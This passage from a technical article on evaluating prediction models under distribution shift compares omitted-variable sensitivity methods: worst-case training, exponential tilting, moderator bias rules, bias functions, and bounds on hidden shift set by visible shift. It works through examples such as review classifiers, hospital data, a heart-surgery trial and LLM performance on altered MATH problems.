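*k* can be read as the strength of an omitted variable only if there is overlap in that variable as well as in the observed features, and the hard problems may not meet this condition. The annotators raised the degree of polynomials, replaced small numbers with ones too large for trial and error, and removed conditions such as symmetry that had made the original easy. If MATH contains no problems that need the kind of reasoning these changes require, no finite C_D is large enough. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* raises the related objection that the hard versions confound difficulty with the type of change.

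Lin and colleagues assume overlap in the full text and any external variables, and they describe a ν² close to 1 as almost perfect overlap. But ν² measures overlap only in what the encoder retains, and an encoder can represent two problems almost identically even when they require different mathematics. The annotators deliberately kept the wording of the hard versions close to the originals. When Huang and colleagues searched for each hard version's original by comparing text embeddings, it nearly always ranked first among all 279 (the mean reciprocal rank was 0.986, where 1 is a perfect search).

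The overlap assumption may still hold for many of the hard problems. The annotators had to make sure that the method for the original problem no longer worked on the hard version, but other problems in MATH may use the method that does work. Someone could check by searching MATH for problems with the same solution method as each hard version.

Familiarity, meaning whether a problem was in the evaluated model's training data, is a harder variable to handle. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias in the simple version may come from factors outside the text. Few such factors come to mind in mathematics, where the correct answer follows from the text, but familiarity is one. If their expectation about GPT-4.1 was right, its training data included all the source problems and none of the target problems. The source then contains no unfamiliar problems, just as the source in an earlier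 example contained no sarcastic reviews, and the covariance formula fails for both versions.

The two failures need different remedies. If MATH contains enough problems of the right kind but the encoder fails to identify them, a better encoder would let the evaluator reweight them. Some of the information seems to be recoverable from the text. *Beyond Normalization* tested a method that uses a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to predict accuracy, and in most pairs the method predicted lower accuracy for the hard version than for the simple one. If MATH contains no problems of the right kind, or no unfamiliar ones, no encoder will help, and the evaluator has to collect new problems with answers.

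### Training against the worst case

The bound can also serve as a training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the source, and doubly robust training minimises the adjusted estimate of the target loss. Lin and colleagues add the margin for omitted variables and choose the model *f* that minimises

$$\hat L_s(f) + k\,\hat\sigma(f)\,\hat\nu(f)$$

With *k* = 0 this is doubly robust training. Larger values prepare the model for a worse target.

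The effect is easiest to see in the variant from the previous section that predicts the label instead of the loss. There the weight includes the model's output η, so the margin grows with the size of the output and penalises confident predictions. Take a model that gives every review the same probability of being positive. In the source 80% of reviews are positive, σ is 0.4, and the evaluator sees no difference between the populations. Training minimises

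$$\log(1+e^{\eta}) - 0.8\,\eta + 0.4\,k\,|\eta|$$

For *k* up to 0.75, the best probability is 0.8 − 0.4*k*, and beyond that it stays at 0.5. Whether this caution pays depends on what the target turns out to be:

| Assumed strength *k* | Probability after training | Target loss if 60% are positive | Target loss if 95% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
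| 0.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first target, the true strength and the best setting are both 0.5. In the second, the omitted variable moves the share of positive reviews by 15 points, which corresponds to a strength of 0.375. The best setting is still zero, because the shift made the original confident prediction even more accurate.

In an experiment on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues knew the true strength. They described each review by its LIWC features, took the ten that best predicted how many "helpful" votes a review received, and generated an artificial label from those ten. They used the same rule for reviews of musical instruments and office products, so the shift between the two would be a covariate shift if all ten features were observed. In each of 100 runs, they hid a random selection of the ten and trained a linear model with the worst-case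 objective, using small neural networks for the density ratio and the label model.

The worst-case model outperformed the doubly robust one on office products by a wider margin as the hidden features got stronger. This is the paper's best evidence for the training method, because the researchers did not use the result to choose *k*. It shows that the method works when given the right strength, but nobody knows that strength in practice.

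For the two real datasets, EmoBank and hate speech, Lin and colleagues tried 11 values of *k*, scaled around a benchmark. They set the benchmark by treating a richer encoder, MPNet, as the long version of the simpler representation they used for training. On both datasets, performance on the target improved as *k* rose above zero, then declined. The gain over doubly robust training was largest when *k* was about 0.8 for EmoBank and about 0.06 for hate speech.

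They infer that much of the shift in EmoBank is unobserved, while hate speech is much less affected. Both conclusions are plausible on other grounds. The EmoBank split is based on the writer's intention, which the text only partly reveals. For hate speech, they suggest that the representation may already capture most of the difference between Reddit and Gab, or that there is little difference, because the Reddit comments come from communities whose members probably resemble Gab's users. If the two groups of users differed more, the site could have produced a confounding shift like the one between the two hospitals.

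However, the best *k* is weak evidence for either conclusion. The second target in the table shows that the best setting can be zero even when an omitted variable is strong, so 0.06 does not establish that the omitted variables in the hate-speech data are weak. The tests also represented the text differently, using LIWC word categories for EmoBank and a more context-sensitive lexicon, SenteCon, for hate speech. This may account for some of the difference between 0.8 and 0.06.

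A high value can be misleading too. The regression loss that Lin and colleagues give leaves out the squared label. For a single target this does not affect which model is best, but it does affect the worst case over several targets. If the model makes one constant prediction, the evaluator sees no difference between the populations, and μ is the average source label, the objective becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 - \mu\eta + k\sigma|\eta|,$$

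and its minimum is at μ − *k*σ as long as that is positive. With the squared label included, and a worst case in which only the average label can change, the best prediction would stay at μ, since the target average might equally well be higher or lower.

The margin therefore pulls predictions towards zero. EmoBank's annotators used a scale from 1 to 5, so if the researchers left the labels on that scale, larger values of *k* lowered the predicted positivity. Lower predictions would probably suit the target sentences better, because their writers meant them to be less positive. A simple check would be to train on the less positive sentences and test on the more positive ones. If *k* = 0.8 reflects the strength of the omitted variable, a similar value should help there too, but if the gain came from the pull towards zero, the gain should disappear.

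Even where the margin doesn't push the model in a particular direction, it may help by restraining the model, as ordinary penalties against overfitting do. Lin and colleagues compared their method with doubly robust and unadjusted training, but not with a doubly robust model that had an ordinary penalty of adjustable size, which would have separated the two explanations. They also used target labels to find the peaks. An evaluator without labels would have to train at the benchmarked strength, so the gain at that setting is the one to expect in practice. Lin and colleagues warn that an overly pessimistic bound can make the trained model worse.

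## Other ways to allow for a shift in what is not observed

The bound based on C_Y and C_D requires two numbers that few evaluators can judge. Evaluators may instead know, for example, how common the outcome is in the target population, or which unrecorded variable has probably changed. Several sensitivity analyses start from such knowledge. Most come from research on generalising experiments, but the first was designed for prediction models.

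### Tilting the labels

Steingrimsson and colleagues do not model the omitted variable at all. They assume that, among cases with the same features, the target's labels follow the source distribution after an "exponential tilt":

$$Q(y \mid w) = \frac{e^{\eta y}\,P(y \mid w)}{E_P[e^{\eta Y} \mid W=w]}$$

Here η is a sensitivity parameter, not the model output it stood for earlier. If η is 0, covariate shift holds. If it is positive, high labels are more common in the target than the features suggest. The general version replaces *y* in the exponent with any fixed increasing function of *y*. For a given η, the target loss is

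$$L(\eta) = E_Q\left[\frac{E_P[\ell\,e^{\eta Y} \mid W]}{E_P[e^{\eta Y} \mid W]}\right]$$

The evaluator can estimate both inner averages from source data, and the outer one needs only target features.

For a yes/no label, the tilt multiplies the odds by e^η. Take a patient whose predicted risk and true source risk are both 0.2. The expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Doubling the odds, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, raises the risk to 1/3 and the expected loss to

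$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8^2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2^2 = 0.24$$

For a patient whose predicted and source risks are both 0.8, the same tilt lowers the expected loss from 0.16 to 0.11, because the predicted outcome becomes more likely. A tilt can therefore raise or lower the overall loss, depending on the model's predictions.

The data cannot reveal η, but the target's outcome rate can. A hospital may know what share of its patients die within ten years without being able to link those deaths to the records it has. If that share is μ, and r̂(W) is the estimated source probability of a positive label, the evaluator solves

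$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{e^{\eta}\,\hat r(W_j)}{e^{\eta}\,\hat r(W_j)+1-\hat r(W_j)} = \mu$$

The left side rises with η, so there is at most one solution. If every patient in the population has a source risk of 0.2, an outcome rate of 1/3 gives e^η = 2.

This can correct a large error. In the earlier example of a classifier that looks for praise, adjusting for the input gave an estimated error rate of 23% when the true rate was 12%, because the mix of labels had changed. An evaluator who knows that 90% of the target reviews are positive gets e^η = 9. The tilted error rates are then 3.57% for reviews with praise and 56.25% for the others, so the overall estimate is 0.84 × 3.57% + 0.16 × 56.25% = 12%. The method works here because label shift multiplies the odds by the same factor at every input, as the tilt assumes. The evaluator does not need to know in advance whether the problem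 is covariate shift or label shift.

The same assumption fails for the two hospitals whose rates of drug abuse reversed. The odds of a positive note fell by a factor of 16 at hospital A and rose by the same factor at hospital B, so no single η describes both. Across the two hospitals, half the notes were positive both before and after the change, so the equation gives η = 0 and an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the true accuracy was 20%. Fitting a separate η to each hospital would solve the problem, but this requires knowing the outcome rate at each.

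The method is also less robust than a doubly robust estimate. For a yes/no label, both parts of the tilted estimate use the model of the label's probability. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that the estimate stays correct if this label model is right but the density ratio is wrong. If the label model is wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, even when the density ratio is right. A second version is doubly robust, but it requires a simple parametric model for the weights.

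### Heart patients in and out of a trial

Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the tilt to the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which followed patients who joined a randomised trial and eligible patients who declined. The source was 430 patients who had declined randomisation and then had surgery, and the target was patients who had surgery as part of the trial. The researchers fitted a model of death within ten years on half of the source patients and evaluated it on the other half.

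In the source, 18.6% of patients died within ten years. The researchers considered death rates in the target from half to double that figure (9.3% to 37.2%), which correspond to values of η from −0.95 to 1.25. Across these rates, the estimated Brier loss ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

That range is wide, but much of its width comes from variation in the assumed death rate. Predicting the assumed death rate for every patient would score 0.08 at the low end and 0.23 at the high end. Better information about deaths in the target population would narrow the range considerably. The application illustrates the method but does not test it, because the researchers did not compare their estimates with the model's actual loss on the trial patients.

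### Multiplying an effect by an imbalance

When the evaluator has a particular variable in mind, they can borrow a rule from researchers who generalise randomised trials, with a treatment effect in place of a loss. A moderator is a variable that changes how well a treatment works. If the trial and the target population differ in a moderator, the average effect differs too. Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator*, wrote the bias of an unadjusted trial result as the moderator's influence on the effect times the difference in the moderator's average between the trial and the target population.

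Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, give the corresponding rule for what remains after adjusting for observed features. If τ is the true average effect in the target and τ_s the adjusted estimate, then

$$\tau - \tau_s = E_Q[\beta(W)\,\Delta_U(W)]$$

The moderation strength, β, is the change in the treatment effect for each one-unit increase in U. The moderator imbalance, Δ_U, is the average of U in the target minus its average in the trial, among people with the same W. If |β| ≤ Γ and |Δ_U| ≤ Λ, the true effect lies within ΓΛ of the estimate.

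For an omitted variable with two values, such as sarcasm, the bias in the estimated loss has the same form. For other variables, the rule holds only if the effect changes linearly with U. In the house-price example, a more uniform finish with the same average lowered the true squared error from 5 to 2, yet a rule based on the average finish would give a bias of zero. Using the squared finish as the moderator would fix this, but the analyst would have to know to use it.

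Asiaee and colleagues tested the rule in simulations. In the main simulation, the moderation strength was 0.5 and the average imbalance was 0.25, so the bias was 0.125. When the imbalance was set correctly, the range never contained the true effect if the assumed moderation strength was below 0.5, and always did once it reached 0.5. This follows almost directly from the formula, because at 0.5 the edge of the range coincides with the true effect. A second simulation let the moderation strength vary with the features and made the outcome nonlinear. Coverage stayed below 95% even at an assumed strength of 1, although the paper's abstract describes the bounds as conservative under misspecification.

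They also express the bound through the shares of variation that U explains, much as C_Y and C_D do. For treatment effects, this requires one more assumption about how much individual effects vary, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. This difficulty does not arise in model evaluation, because the loss on each labelled case is observed.

The range becomes narrower if the source data include the moderator. Nguyen and colleagues had data from a trial of help for smokers in addiction treatment. The trial measured how addicted participants were to cigarettes, but the national survey that represented the target population did not. They could estimate the moderator's influence from the trial, so they only had to propose plausible averages for the target. An evaluator of the review classifier could likewise pay someone to mark the sarcastic reviews in the source.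 If the error rate is 10% for plain reviews and 40% for sarcastic ones, and between 30% and 70% of the target reviews are sarcastic, the overall error rate in the target is between 19% and 31%.

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) object in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* that this approach suits cases where one known variable accounts for the difference, whereas there are usually many unknown ones. They propose specifying the difference in outcomes directly, as a "bias function" of the observed features. To apply this to a loss, the analyst would propose how much the expected loss changes at each value of W, average the change over the target and add it to the estimate. This covers any cause of the change, including a new definition of the label, and requires overlap only in W. But the analyst has to guess the bias as a whole, rather than parts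 of it that might be easier to judge.

### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

An analyst may know neither the outcome rate nor which variable is missing. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) investigated whether the observed difference between populations indicates the size of the unobserved difference. They used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses.

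For each pair of sites that ran the same experiment, one study treated one site as the source and the other as a target where only covariates, such as age, education and political ideology, were known. It then built 95% prediction intervals for the effect measured at the target site. Intervals that adjusted for the covariates contained this effect too rarely. Sometimes they did worse than intervals that assumed no difference between the sites, because they underestimated the remaining uncertainty.

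The researchers next measured both shifts in standard deviations. Let φ be a quantity computed for each participant whose average is the experimental effect, and let φ_s(W) be its source average given the covariates. The two measures are

$$t_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{E_Q[\phi-\phi_s(W)]}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\phi-\phi_s(W))}, \qquad t_{\text{visible}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(E_Q[W_k]-E_P[W_k])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(W_k)}}$$

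The first is the conditional shift and the second is the covariate shift, averaged over K uncorrelated covariates. In most pairs the conditional shift was smaller in size than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger.

Adjustment can fail even when the hidden shift is no larger than the visible one by the standardised measures. Suppose the covariates explain 4% of the variance in φ, and both the explained and the unexplained parts shift by 0.1 of their own standard deviations in the same direction. In units of φ's standard deviation, the explained part contributes 0.02 to the difference and the unexplained part 0.098. Adjustment removes only the explained part, which is about a sixth of the total.

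If the hidden shift is no larger than the visible one, the effect in the target lies within

$$\hat\theta_s \pm t_{\text{visible}} \times \mathrm{sd}_P(\phi-\phi_s(W)),$$

where θ̂_s is the adjusted estimate. These intervals achieved 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift also did, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had set the limit on that shift using data from the targets. When Jin and colleagues instead learned the usual ratio of hidden to visible shift from other experiments at the same sites, coverage was close to 95% and the intervals were nearly as short as those based on the true ratios.

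### Why hidden and visible shifts might be similar

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model. Divide all combinations of observed and unobserved characteristics into many small groups that are equally common in the source. The target arises when chance makes each group slightly more or less common, independently of the others. For any function ψ of these characteristics, the difference between its averages in a source sample of size *n* and a target sample of size *m* then has a variance of about

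$$\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}+\delta^2\right)\mathrm{Var}_P(\psi)$$

The same δ² applies to every ψ, observed or not, so the analyst can estimate it from the covariates. In an experiment, some of the variation in φ also comes from random treatment assignment. Experimenters keep the assignment probabilities the same, so that part of the variation does not shift, which makes the standardised conditional shift smaller than the covariate shift.

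These results concern experimental effects, not model losses. If φ is replaced with the loss, the standardised conditional shift is (L − L_s)/σ, so the same interval would be L_s ± t_visible σ. But a loss has no randomised treatment to keep part of it stable. Under the random-shift model, its conditional shift would be as large on average as the covariate shift. With many covariates, the interval would contain the true loss only about 68% of the time, and it would have to be nearly twice as wide for 95% coverage.

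Jin and colleagues also limit their claim to settings like these replications, where laboratories tried to do the same thing and differed by accident. They exclude cases where one site deliberately recruits students and another middle-aged people, or where researchers change the experimental materials. They also exclude cases where researchers match the observed covariates across sites, because the observed shift then vanishes and gives no information about the unobserved one. In a further dataset of 13 participant panels that had been chosen to be different, the intervals still had valid coverage but were wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues suggest that deliberate selection had made the panels differ more in observed variables than in unobserved ones.

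### Combining deliberate and accidental differences

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, allow for both kinds of difference. They reweight the source data to adjust for covariates that differ by more than chance would explain, and treat the rest of the shift as random. The remaining δ² widens the interval, as extra sampling error would. Their method estimates average outcomes, which are closer to average losses than treatment effects are.

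If δ is 0.05, for example, a source sample of any size is worth at most 1/δ² = 400 cases for estimating the target's average. The method's guarantee also holds only on average over the targets that chance might have produced, so the estimate for any particular target can still be biased.

The crucial assumption is that no hidden variable shifts much more than the visible ones. In the example with reviews of equal length, σ was 0.367, so δ = 0.05 would add about 3.6 points to either side of a 95% interval around 16%, but the true error rate was 28%. The share of sarcastic reviews had risen by a full standard deviation, 20 times the typical shift that δ describes.

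On the replication data, the new estimators were more accurate than standard reweighting, with up to 40% lower error for one hypothesis. Jin and Rothenhäusler also estimated the share of people earning over $50,000 in one American state from data on another. Coverage improved, but the intervals still contained the true share too rarely for some target states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Earlier analyses with DISDE also showed large conditional shifts between states. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the outcome may have shifted more than the covariates, and propose increasing δ² for the outcome in a sensitivity analysis, though the analyst would again have to choose a value that cannot be estimated from the covariates.

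### What each method asks for

In the earlier example with both length and sarcasm, the evaluator adjusts for length and estimates an error rate of 22%, but the true rate is 34% because sarcasm has become more common.

| Method | What the analyst assumes or knows | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from C_Y and C_D | The omitted variable is at most as strong as length | 11% to 33% |
| Product rule | Sarcasm changes the error rate by at most 30 points, and its share differs by at most 40 points | 10% to 34% |
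| Bias function | The error rate at each length is up to 15 points higher in the target | 22% to 37% |
| Hidden shift bounded by visible shift | Sarcasm and other hidden differences cause a standardised shift no larger than that of length | 0% to 56% |
| Exponential tilt | The share of positive reviews in the target | One figure for each share |

The interval based on the visible shift is the widest because the share of long reviews rose from 20% to 60%, which is one standard deviation. The same method gave fairly short intervals in the replications. The width of its intervals depends on how much the covariates moved, whereas the widths from the product rule and the bias function depend on the analyst's assumptions. In this example, the product rule's range reaches the true value only because the analyst allowed for the full effect of sarcasm and its full increase. Halving either limit would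 give a range of 16% to 28%, which excludes the true value.

A different method works best for the forum with a stricter definition of hate speech. Its comments have not changed, so the visible shift is zero and the interval shrinks to the old error rate. A bias function can represent the new definition if someone can guess how many more errors it causes. If the moderators know what share of comments now counts as hate speech, they can use the tilt to turn that share into an estimate. The estimate will be approximate, because a stricter definition may change the odds more for borderline comments than for obvious ones.
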